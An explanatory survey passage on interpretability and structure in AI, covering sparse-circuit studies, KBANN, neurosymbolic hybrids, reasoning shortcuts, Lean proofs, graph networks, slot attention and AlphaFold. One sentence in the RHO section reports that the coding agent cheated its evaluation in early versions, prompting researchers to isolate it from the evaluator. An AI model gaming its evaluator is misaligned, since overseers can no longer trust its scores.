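Gao and colleagues plot each model's error at predicting ordinary code on the horizontal axis and its average circuit size on the vertical axis. Lower is better on both, so the best models are at the lower left.

A hypothetical model at 1.3 on the horizontal axis and 100 on the vertical would have a prediction error of 1.3, meaning that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−1.3, or about 27%. A typical task would need about 100 connections, although the whole model would have far more. Gao and colleagues found that circuits in dense models were roughly 16 times larger at the same prediction error, so a dense model with this error would be at about 1.3 and 1,600.

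Making the sparse model even sparser might move its point to 1.4 and 50. The circuits would be half the size, but the probability of the correct token would fall to about 25%. The trade-off is that, for a model of a given total size, more zeros make the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Longer training generally improves the predictions but makes the circuits larger.

The whole curve moves towards the lower left as the model gets bigger. If Gao and colleagues widen the network but keep the same number of nonzero weights, both measures improve, perhaps to 1.25 and 70 in this example. There are more possible connections to choose from, and each neuron has fewer nonzero weights. The trade-off between interpretability and performance therefore depends on the size of the model.

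### What the circuits reveal, and their cost

Understanding a circuit sometimes let Gao and colleagues predict a model's mistakes. One model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Understanding each of the three circuits that the researchers studied by hand took about one researcher-day.

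Sparse models are 100 to 1,000 times less computationally efficient to train and run than dense ones. One reason is that the fastest units on an H100 graphics processor work on solid blocks of numbers and cannot easily skip scattered zeros. These units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The plot of capability against circuit size does not show how much computation each model uses. With equal computation, the dense models would be far more capable.

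OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models: more efficient training methods, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. As a first step toward extraction, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their vectors at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. A year later, Barez and colleagues still considered it challenging to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

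### Does the model really use the circuit?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on three English-language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, and the result on the third was weaker and less consistent. However, a small circuit is a good explanation only if the full model works the same way.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita left", the model should normally continue with "she". Drori instead required "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's, a pattern the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 neurons and channels that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the real task. The method can evidently switch off the right parts to assemble a circuit for something the full model does not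 do.

Pruning can also find the wrong circuit for a real task. Drori pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman, which a circuit can get right using either name alone. Many of the 77 successful attempts produced circuits that failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. Some neurons also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

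Drori set switched-off parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity, which may be more faithful. With averages, though, even the pronoun task needed about 100 neurons and channels. The problem is with the pruning method, so weight-sparse training may still produce clearer models. But it makes the plot's vertical axis a less reliable measure of interpretability, because researchers who aim only for smaller circuits may get misleading ones.

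Circuit size also depends on the search method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control how an ordinary dense model matches verbs to their subjects. This count is not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' results because one neuron in a dense model can have thousands of connections.

### Describing single weights and neurons

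Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested sparse models without looking for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python condition for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The condition had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect and keep doing so reliably on new text.

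By this test, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model were interpretable. In the fairest comparison, between two models that Drori trained with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helped, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable description. The conditions could refer only to nearby words, so weights with more abstract functions would have failed. Even a successful condition shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

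*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once instead of limiting the connections between them. In its main model, a small network trained on children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. A language model given only a short description of a neuron could tell whether a passage activated it 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's performance.

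Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula to their prediction error:

error = 1.696 / (M^0.038 × K^0.015)

Here M is proportional to the number of neurons in a layer, and K is the number that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the error by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3%. To offset this, M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3. The formula therefore gives the performance lost to sparsity, which is fairly small. But they measured how well descriptions worked for only one of the sparse models, so the formula does not show how much interpretability improves with each step towards sparsity.

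### Can the results share one axis?

| Measure of interpretability | Models compared | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model and appearance of its curves | Additive and other models of tables | Whether readers draw the right conclusions |
| Ratings by users | Five kinds of machine-learning model | Whether users can predict the model's answers |
| Design of the category tree | Symbolic and neural taxonomic networks | Any test of how readable the tree is |
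| Connections in the smallest circuit | Sparse and dense transformers | Whether the full model works like the circuit |
| Share of weights with a reliable description | Sparse and dense transformers | What each weight does when it matters |
| Accuracy of neuron descriptions | Transformers with few or many active neurons | How neurons work together |

These measures have no common unit, so a user's rating cannot be converted into a number of connections. They can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Gao and colleagues tested whether a circuit still worked if every neuron in it could take only two values. Such a circuit is easier to explain because the explanation can leave out how strongly each neuron responds. Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, even though their circuits were larger. Making a model sparser can therefore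 improve one measure of interpretability and worsen another.

A trade-off curve applies only to one measure and one family of models. Gao and colleagues' curve is for small transformers that predict Python code, so it cannot show how much performance a readable model of medical records would lose. Similarly, the good results of additive models on tables are little evidence about language. None of these studies compared hand-written rules, a structured network and an ordinary deep network on the same test of interpretability, which a direct test of the two inequalities would require.

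## What is gained when rules or programs are joined to a neural network?

In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin tested hand-written rules, an ordinary neural network and a hybrid of the two on the same data. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes the hybrid, KBANN, which turns a set of rules into a network and then trains it on examples. Towell and Shavlik also developed a way to turn the trained network back into rules.

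### From a rule to a network

Suppose a rule makes A true if B, C and D are true and E is false. KBANN creates a unit for A and connects it to the units for the four conditions. Each condition that must be true gets a weight of ω, and each one that must be false gets −ω. The unit also has a bias, a threshold that its input has to exceed. If P conditions must be true, the bias is

(P − ½) × ω

Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, so the bias here is 2.5 × 4 = 10. The unit's activity is 1 / (1 + e^−(input − bias)), which is close to 1 when the input is well above the bias and close to 0 when it is well below.

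| Conditions | Input | Input − bias | Activity of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D true, E false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| All four true | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B and C true, D and E false | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B, C and E true, D false | 4 | −6 | 0.002 |

If several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit. Otherwise, meeting half the conditions of one rule and half of another's could activate the conclusion.

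So far, the network only implements the rules, so it gives the same answers and cannot be more accurate, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma implies. KBANN then adds connections with weights near zero, including connections to facts that the rules ignore, and trains the whole network with back-propagation. Training can strengthen these new connections or weaken the original ones.

### A test on DNA

The best-known test used promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. The dataset has 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The rules, taken from the biological literature, require particular letters about 10 and 35 positions before the gene starts, and a further pattern, called the conformation, that reflects how the DNA twists. No sequence met every condition, so the rules classified all 106 as non-promoters and were right half the time.

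*Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990) lists the errors of several other methods. The researchers trained each learning system on 105 sequences, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every sequence.

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 53 |
| Decision tree (ID3) | 19 |
| Nearest neighbour | 13 |
| A biologist's hand-made method | 12 |
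| Ordinary neural network | 8 |
| KBANN | 4 |

The hybrid did better than both the rules and the ordinary network. But it beat the network by only four sequences, and its much larger lead over the rules depends on applying them strictly. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, dropped the conformation requirement and accepted a region if it met all but two of its listed conditions. The rules then classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly without a neural network or training, one more than the ordinary network did.

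Ortega found "all but two" by trying different numbers on the whole dataset, which gave his rules an advantage. When he chose the number using 85 sequences and tested it on 21 others, accuracy averaged 92.5%, about the same as the ordinary network's. His two changes also drew on what earlier researchers had learned by training systems such as KBANN, so training a network had helped people find a better way to use their own rules.

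Starting with rules helped much more when examples were scarce. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's with small training sets, and about four points lower with the largest set of promoters. On a second task, finding the places where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences, the ordinary network was two points better once it had enough examples. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules for this task were too sparse to help much, or that they kept the network from finding a very different solution.

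### From the network back to rules

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) observe that trained weights tend to form clusters. Their method therefore groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, and removes groups that never affect the result. It then retrains the biases and writes a rule for each unit.

Suppose a unit with a bias of 11 has three connections with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1. One strong connection and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is below the bias, while two strong connections alone add up to 12.2, which is above it. The weak connections therefore make no difference, and the unit follows the rule "at least two of the three strongly connected inputs are true".

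Real rules were harder to read. One extracted rule accepts the region 35 positions before the gene if

4.0 × (letters matching pattern 1) + 1.5 × (letters matching pattern 2) − 1.5 × (letters matching pattern 3) > 10

Towell and Shavlik call the promoter rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the 3,000 connections they came from. They found no significant loss of accuracy on promoters, and on the second DNA task the rules were slightly more accurate than the network. They think extracting the rules removed weak connections that had fit chance patterns in the training data. On these small problems, people could therefore have a readable system without giving up accuracy.

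However, the rules rarely reproduced the network's mistakes. On the promoter training data, the rules and the network gave the same answer 99% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the network was wrong. A biologist therefore usually couldn't use the rules to find out why the network had misclassified a sequence.

Towell and Shavlik also assume that units keep their meanings during training. They label each extracted rule with the name its unit had before training, such as "minus 35". In the trained networks they examined, meanings were usually quite stable, but they cite other work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

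### Why trainable rules become blurred

Towell and Shavlik suggest that rules in network form are easier to improve because training can change them in very small steps. This flexibility also makes the rules less definite. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) summarises the trade-off as "the more learnable, the less interpretable".

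Their subject is the control of heating and cooling in buildings, where a typical rule is "if the temperature is above 20°C, turn on the air conditioner". An ordinary rule switches abruptly at 20°C. Moving the threshold slightly changes nothing at most temperatures, so training gets no signal about which way to move it. A trainable version replaces the switch with a smooth curve:

strength of "on" = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(temperature − 20))

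At 21°C, γ = 1 gives 0.73, while γ = 10 gives 0.99995. With γ = 10 the rule is almost as clear as the original, but its slope at that temperature is more than 400 times smaller than with γ = 1, so training gets a much weaker signal. Graf and Emami's trainable decision trees make the rule even less clear, because each branch can compare a weighted sum of every input with its threshold. A branch that once tested only the temperature may end up testing a mixture of temperature, price and several other inputs.

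Stan and colleagues divide 273 studies into 29% that extract symbols from trained networks, 26% that add symbolic knowledge during training, and 45% that build hybrids with a lasting symbolic part. KBANN belongs to the second group, and its extraction method belongs to the first. A hybrid can keep its rules exact by leaving them outside the network.

### Questions that become programs

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures this way. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, tested it on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. One question asks whether a red object, which is to the left of a green cube, matches a purple matte object in shape. The system translates it into a program with roughly these steps:

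1. Find the green cube.
2. Find the objects to its left.
3. Keep the red one.
4. Find the purple matte object.
5. Compare the shapes of the two objects.

One network represents each object in the picture as a vector, and another translates the question. People wrote the operations in the program. To decide whether an object is a cube, the system converts its vector into a "shape" vector and measures how similar this is to a learned vector for "cube":

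probability of cube = 1 / (1 + e^−(similarity − γ)/τ)

If γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 95%, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 27%. Each step passes on a probability for each object, so a person can see which objects the program selected.

The system learned its concepts and its translations from pictures, questions and answers alone, without labels for colours or examples of programs. Mao and colleagues had to begin with short questions about simple scenes and add harder ones gradually. With all the training data, the system was no better than the leading neural models. With a tenth of the pictures, it was far ahead:

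| Model | All training pictures | 10% of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| TbD (neural modules) | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| MAC (neural attention) | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The concept learner had less to learn because people had already programmed operations such as filtering and counting. Separate vectors for the objects do not explain this result, since TbD and MAC reached only 52.6% and 51.2% accuracy with a tenth of the pictures even when Mao and colleagues gave them object features too. The concept learner also scored 98.8% on larger scenes and longer questions than those it had trained on, compared with 91.9% for TbD.

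CLEVR suited this design unusually well because its creators had generated the questions from programs. The system's object detector had also been trained on 4,000 similar scenes with a box marked around each object. On photographs, where questions fit less neatly into a short list of operations, the system performed only about as well as ordinary neural models.

### Digits learned from sums

DeepProbLog is a programming language that joins neural networks to logical rules with probabilities. In the main experiment of Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, the system saw pairs of handwritten digits and was told only their sum. For a 3 and a 5, the label was 8, and nothing indicated which picture was which. The program contained a single rule, which in ordinary notation is:

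if picture X shows m, picture Y shows n, and Z = m + n, then the sum of X and Y is Z

A neural network gives each picture a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. To find the probability that the sum is 8, DeepProbLog adds up every way of making 8. Suppose the network gives the first picture an 80% chance of being a 3 and 20% of being a 5, and the second a 70% chance of being a 5 and 30% of being a 3. The probability of 8 is

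0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

If the correct sum is 8, training raises this probability. A small increase in the first picture's chance of being a 3 raises this probability by 0.7 times as much, while the same increase in its chance of being a 5 raises it by only 0.3 times as much. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first picture as a 3, even though nobody has labelled it.

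Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. It also outperformed a better ordinary network that processed the two pictures separately. After a small change to the rule, it could add three-digit numbers without more training, which the ordinary network could not do. Accuracy was somewhat lower on these longer numbers because errors accumulate. If the system read each digit correctly 98% of the time, it would get all six digits right only 89% of the time.

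The exact rules also helped in a sorting task, where a network learned when to swap two numbers and a program supplied the rest of the method. After training on lists of up to six numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 perfectly. An earlier hybrid that trained on lists of four sorted 20.65% of the 64-number lists correctly. But DeepProbLog's training time rose from 11 seconds for lists of two to 245 seconds for lists of six, so the time needed for exact reasoning can grow quickly.

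### Right sums from wrong digits

In the digit example, reading the pictures as 5 and 3 would also have given the correct sum. Suppose 3s appear only with 5s in the training data, and 5s only with 3s. A network could then read every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3 and still get every training sum right, but it would answer 10 when given two 3s.

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system satisfies its rules and gives correct answers while misreading the concepts. It differs from leakage, where a concept's score contains extra information, because in a shortcut the score's label is wrong even if the score contains nothing extra. For example, the explanation "5 + 3 = 8" is short, readable and arithmetically correct even when the system has misidentified both pictured digits.

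Simple algebra shows when this can happen. Let e(a) be the amount by which the network misreads the digit a. If a and b appear together and their sum is right, then

e(a) + e(b) = 0

so one digit must be too high by as much as the other is too low. If a also appears with another a, then 2e(a) = 0, so the network must read a correctly, and every digit that appears with a must be correct too. A system that gets every sum right on all possible pairs therefore can't have this problem.

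Now suppose every training pair contains one even and one odd digit. The network can read each even digit as one too high and each odd digit as one too low, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 3. It reads 4 + 7 as 5 + 6, which is still 11. It therefore gets every training sum right while misreading all ten digits. But when both digits are odd, as in 3 + 5, it reads 2 + 4 and answers 6 instead of 8.

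Only two consistent readings of the digits fit all the sums, the correct one and the shifted one. Training does not favor either one, because exchanging the labels 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on leaves the probability of every odd sum unchanged. If the network's ten outputs start with random weights of the same kind, both readings are equally likely, so about half of the networks that learn all the sums should take the shortcut and misread every digit. Neurosymbolic systems have no general rate, because the risk depends on the rules and the training data.

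A similar problem arose in the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner. In one version of CLEVR, all the training cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all the cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. When Mao and colleagues trained the concepts directly on these pictures, the system learned to identify shapes by their colours, and it did poorly when they swapped the two sets of colours. By contrast, Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the wins and losses from 256 rounds of a game with coins and coloured balls, and it learned to identify both the coins and the colours correctly.

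Several remedies follow from the algebra:

- More varied examples can rule out the wrong reading. In the even-and-odd case, reliably correct sums for pairs of 3s and 5s would be enough.
- Labels for a single digit can also be enough. If the network reads every 3 correctly, the even digits that appear with 3 must be correct, and so must the other odd digits.
- Training several networks can reveal the problem, because some will learn the correct reading and others the shifted one. The chance that five networks all agree is 1 in 16. Disagreement does not show which reading is correct, however, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

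More examples of the same kind would not help, nor would enforcing the addition rule more strictly, since the shifted reading already satisfies it. For the coloured shapes, Mao and colleagues instead trained the parts that extract shape and colour beforehand and kept them fixed while the system learned the concepts. Accuracy was then 98.8% with the original colours and 98.9% with the reversed ones.

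Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report both a system's accuracy and how often it satisfies its constraints. A system that relies on a reasoning shortcut can score perfectly on both measures, so researchers also have to check the concepts it has learned.

### A robot controller made of code

In more recent hybrids, a neural network may write the symbolic part. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) use a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) to write the software that controls a robot arm. The resulting Python files determine which task the arm does, how it approaches an object and when it tries again, and they call neural networks to find objects and plan grasps.

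The agent improves the code by trial and error in a simulator. It takes an existing version, checks where it failed, edits several files and runs tests. The method generally keeps a new version only if it gets more reward than its parent on a small set of tasks. It also keeps versions that are best at just one task, because they may lead to better ones later. In one run, 87 versions were still in use at the end, and the final controller came from one of a few productive branches. After the search, the code no longer changes. In two of the three tests, no language model runs while the robot is working.

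One of these tests, LIBERO-PRO, changes the starting positions of objects or the description of the task. Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared RHO with two neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and with CaP-Agent0, which has a language model write and correct code during each attempt:

| System | Success on LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA (neural network) | 0.0% |
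| π0.5 (neural network) | 12.83% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 18.17% |
| RHO | 45.0% |

On this test, RHO had a more readable controller than the neural networks and was much more successful, though it still failed more than half the time. The use of code may account for only part of the difference, because RHO could practise in the simulator and learn from its failures, while the neural networks had trained on demonstrations.

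On Robosuite, another set of robot tasks, RHO succeeded in 70.0% of 700 attempts, against 68.29% for CaP-Agent0, a difference small enough to be chance. The clearer gain is that RHO needs less computation during each attempt. CaP-Agent0 may call a language model up to 66 times per attempt, whereas RHO does this work in advance. When CaP-Agent0 can write code only once, its success rate falls to 24%.

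In the remaining test, a language model stayed in control of the robot while RHO improved the model's instructions, tools and supporting code. The success rate rose from 23.5% to 44.3%, but people would still have to understand the language model to explain many of the robot's decisions.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof in the language Lean is also a symbolic product, and it allows a much stronger test than trials in a simulator. Lean's small core program checks whether each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. If the proof passes, the theorem holds in every case it covers, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. RHO's 70.0% success rate, from 490 successes in 700 simulator trials, does not guarantee that the next attempt will work.

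AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, is a hybrid of this kind. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into Lean.

The neural network generated the steps and a symbolic program checked them. The checking adds certainty without limiting which steps the network can generate, so the combination is not a compromise between symbolic AI and deep learning.

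People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may look like a familiar statement but mean something different. The proof checker cannot detect this, because the proof is valid for the statement as written.

### Reading, checking and understanding

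A long Lean proof can make it certain that a theorem is true but leave mathematicians unsure why, even if each step is clear. This is one reason to look for simpler proofs of settled results. A robot controller, by contrast, can have readable code that may not work. *Robotics Harness Optimization*, the project page for RHO, advertises "a frozen, readable codebase you can inspect", but an engineer who has read all the code still needs to test it.

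Readable code also makes some checks easier. If every movement command passes through one function, an engineer can add a speed limit there that applies to every task. But a rule such as "do not move near a person" depends on the neural network that detects people. If the network mistakes a person for a chair, the robot may hit them even though the program followed the rule exactly.

Neither kind of check explains the network that produced the output. This matters less for a finished Lean proof, because Lean rejects invalid proofs however they were written, and more when the only test is a score. In early versions of RHO, the coding agent cheated, so Elmaaroufi and colleagues had to separate it from the evaluator and restrict its access to the simulator. People could inspect the agent's finished code for tricks, but could not use it to predict what the agent would try on its next task.

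## Does built-in structure keep its advantage as models grow?

KBANN's lead over an ordinary network shrank as its training set grew, and the neural trees in *Taxonomic Networks* needed many images before they overtook the symbolic trees. If these results are typical, a structured system that outperforms an ordinary network in a small experiment may fall behind when the ordinary network has more data and computing power.

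### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), thinks built-in knowledge typically loses its advantage as computation grows. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he observes that researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, which makes human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system, but computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search or learning, which he considers the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation.

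His examples come from four fields. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, when most computer-chess researchers were trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features.

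Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", and build in only methods for discovering such things. Taken literally, this advice rules out many structured neural representations.

His own examples are less one-sided. The chess program won by searching through explicit positions and legal moves, so its victory was a success for symbolic AI with a lot of computing power. He also grants that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every place in an image, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. This built-in assumption about space survived because it did not stop the networks from improving with more data and computation.

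### The case for structure

A year earlier, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, had argued for more structure. They accepted that structured methods had been valuable when data and computing power were expensive, and that it became rational to give up some efficiency for flexibility once both were cheap. But they thought deep learning was still poor at combining familiar parts in new ways, and that built-in structure would help.

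An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learning system prefer some solutions to others regardless of the data. Suppose a network has to find the centre of mass of ten planets. The order of the planets does not affect the answer, but there are 3,628,800 orders, and an ordinary network may have to learn separately that many of them are equivalent. A network that applies one function to every planet and adds up the results gives the same answer for every order from the start.

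Battaglia and colleagues warn that a mismatched bias can make a system worse. A made-up example shows how this affects scaling. Suppose that after n training examples, the percentage of wrong answers is:

Ordinary network: 1000 / √n

Structured network: 5 + 200 / √n

With 10,000 examples, the structured network has a 7% error rate and the ordinary network has 10%. They are level at 25,600 examples. With a million, the ordinary network's error rate falls to 1%, but the structured network's is still 5.2%, because 5 percentage points of its error come from a built-in assumption that is only roughly true, and more data doesn't remove them.

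If the assumption were exactly true, the 5 would disappear. The structured network would then make a fifth as many errors as the ordinary network at any amount of data, and the ordinary network would need 25 times as many examples to match it. So whether structure keeps its advantage depends heavily on whether the assumption is exactly true or only approximately true.

### How a graph network works

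A graph consists of items, called nodes, and links between them, called edges. The main example in Battaglia and colleagues' paper is a set of balls joined by springs. Each ball is a node, with a vector for its position, velocity and mass. Each spring is an edge, and one further vector describes the whole system, such as the strength of gravity. A graph network updates them in six steps:

1. A learned function takes each spring, the two balls it joins and the system vector, and produces a new vector for the spring. This might represent the force it exerts.
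2. The network adds up the new vectors of the springs attached to each ball.
3. A second learned function uses that total to update the ball.
4. The network adds up the vectors of all the springs.
5. It does the same for all the balls.
6. A third learned function uses both totals to update the system vector.

Suppose three balls lie on a line at positions 0, 3 and 7. One spring joins the first two and another joins the last two. Each spring has a natural length of 2 and pulls with a force equal to the distance it has stretched. The first spring has stretched by 1, so it pulls the first ball right and the middle ball left with a force of 1. The second has stretched by 2, so it pulls the middle ball right and the last ball left with a force of 2. The net forces on the three balls are therefore 1 to the right, 1 to the right and 2 to the left, which sum to zero, as Newton's third law requires.

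The network uses the same function for every spring, so after training on three balls it can process thirty without new weights. A reader also knows which vector belongs to which spring, and that two balls with no spring between them cannot affect each other directly. But the network isn't explicitly trained to make a spring's vector represent force. The vector may contain a mixture of quantities that predicts the motion equally well, so the reader still has to work out what it represents.

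Battaglia and colleagues also describe a transformer as working on a graph in which every word is linked to every other. On this view, the most successful design in deep learning already has some of the structure they recommend, because it applies the same functions to every item and learns how strongly to use each link. In practice, they disagree with Sutton about how many links people should fix in advance.

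### How slots find objects

A graph network of this kind needs somebody to tell it what the objects are. Slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, tries to find them in a picture. An image network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each small region. The method then starts with several random vectors, the slots, and repeats the following steps, usually three times:

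1. Compare every region with every slot, using a dot product.
2. Convert each region's scores into shares that add up to 1, so that the slots compete for it.
3. Give each slot the average of the regions' vectors, weighted by its shares.
4. Update the slot with a learned function.

Take two slots, A and B, and three regions. The first two regions show a red ball and score 2 for A and 0 for B. The third shows a blue cube and scores 0 for A and 2 for B. A's share of each ball region is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 0.88, and its share of the cube is 0.12. If "redness" is 1 for the ball and 0 for the cube, the new averages are:

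Slot A: (0.88 + 0.88) / (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.12) = 0.94

Slot B: (0.12 + 0.12) / (0.12 + 0.12 + 0.88) = 0.21

The slots now differ more clearly in colour, which can make the next round of competition more decisive.

Locatello and colleagues trained the system to redraw pictures from its slots, without telling it where the objects were. They measured how well its grouping of pixels matched the real objects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On computer-generated scenes with up to six objects, slot attention scored 98.8, and a version with an ordinary network in its place scored 60.4. The slots share the same weights, so the researchers could increase the number of slots from 7 to 11 after training, and the system still separated objects well in scenes with up to ten.

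People can find mistakes by looking at a map of the regions assigned to each slot, but the slot itself is still an unlabelled vector. The researchers also expected the method to perform poorly on images with complicated backgrounds and textures, which include most photographs.

### Slots against large vision models

Later systems deal with this by building slots from the features of large pretrained networks. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) compared such slots with the original features. One of the networks was DINOv2, which Meta trained on a large collection of unlabeled photographs. DINOv2 represents each picture as 256 vectors, while the slot version uses seven shorter ones, or about 55 times fewer numbers.

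The researchers generated scenes containing objects of various shapes, sizes and materials, and held back 20% of the combinations of these properties for testing. A second network learned to answer questions about the scenes. The table gives its accuracy on the held-back combinations in CLEVRTex, one of three visual worlds. Each row has roughly half as many combinations in the training pictures as the row above.

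| Variety in training | Small answering network: DINOv2 | Small: slots | Larger answering network: DINOv2 | Larger: slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Low | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots were better at every level with a small answering network. With a larger one, the original features did better when training was varied, and the two performed equally well when it was not. Slots also did better with fewer training images. But they never gained more than 1.6 points in the other two visual worlds, so the 12-point lead in the table is unusual.

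Having fewer vectors does not explain the gain. When the researchers compressed DINOv2's features into seven vectors without using slots, accuracy on CLEVRTex fell, so the object structure evidently helped. But the slots had extra training on images from the same visual domain, and the compute comparison includes only the answering network.

The researchers also gave an answering network the true properties of every object, but its accuracy on new combinations still dropped notably when training lacked variety. Perfect slots would therefore not be enough, because the network that uses them has to generalise too. In the Raven's system, by contrast, the image network was the weak point.

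Slots may not be the best way to find objects. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) used general segmentation models, which learn to outline objects in pictures, and then encoded each object separately. This worked very well on unfamiliar images. The final representation still has one vector per object, but a large general model, rather than slot attention, separates the objects.

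### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts that shape. When Jumper and colleagues (2021) developed AlphaFold 2, the public database contained only about 170,000 experimentally determined structures, so they built a lot of geometry into the model. AlphaFold 2 treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, and places the other atoms by choosing angles of rotation around chemical bonds. A mechanism called invariant point attention compares amino acids, and its results don't change when the whole protein is rotated.

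At a blind protein structure prediction contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a typical atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

Abramson and colleagues (2024) built AlphaFold 3 without the rigid bodies, bond angles and invariant point attention used in AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 starts with random positions for all the atoms and repeatedly adjusts them, a method called diffusion. Training presents the molecules in random orientations so that the network can learn from examples what AlphaFold 2 had built in. Removing the built-in structure made the system more general, because rigid amino acids don't help describe DNA or a drug. In a test on 428 combinations of a protein and a small molecule, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 76% of the time. Vina, a standard docking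 program, did so about 52% of the time, even though it was given the protein's true structure.

The change had drawbacks. AlphaFold 3 got a molecule's handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on that test, which is like drawing a left hand in place of a right one, and it sometimes puts atoms on top of each other. It also kept one important piece of built-in structure, updating its information about each pair of amino acids using the triangles they form with a third.

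*SimpleFold* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes even the triangle updates. It uses a general transformer with 3 billion weights and is competitive with leading specialised systems. But it was trained on about nine million structures that earlier systems had predicted, so it may have learned from them much of the geometry that people once built into the network.

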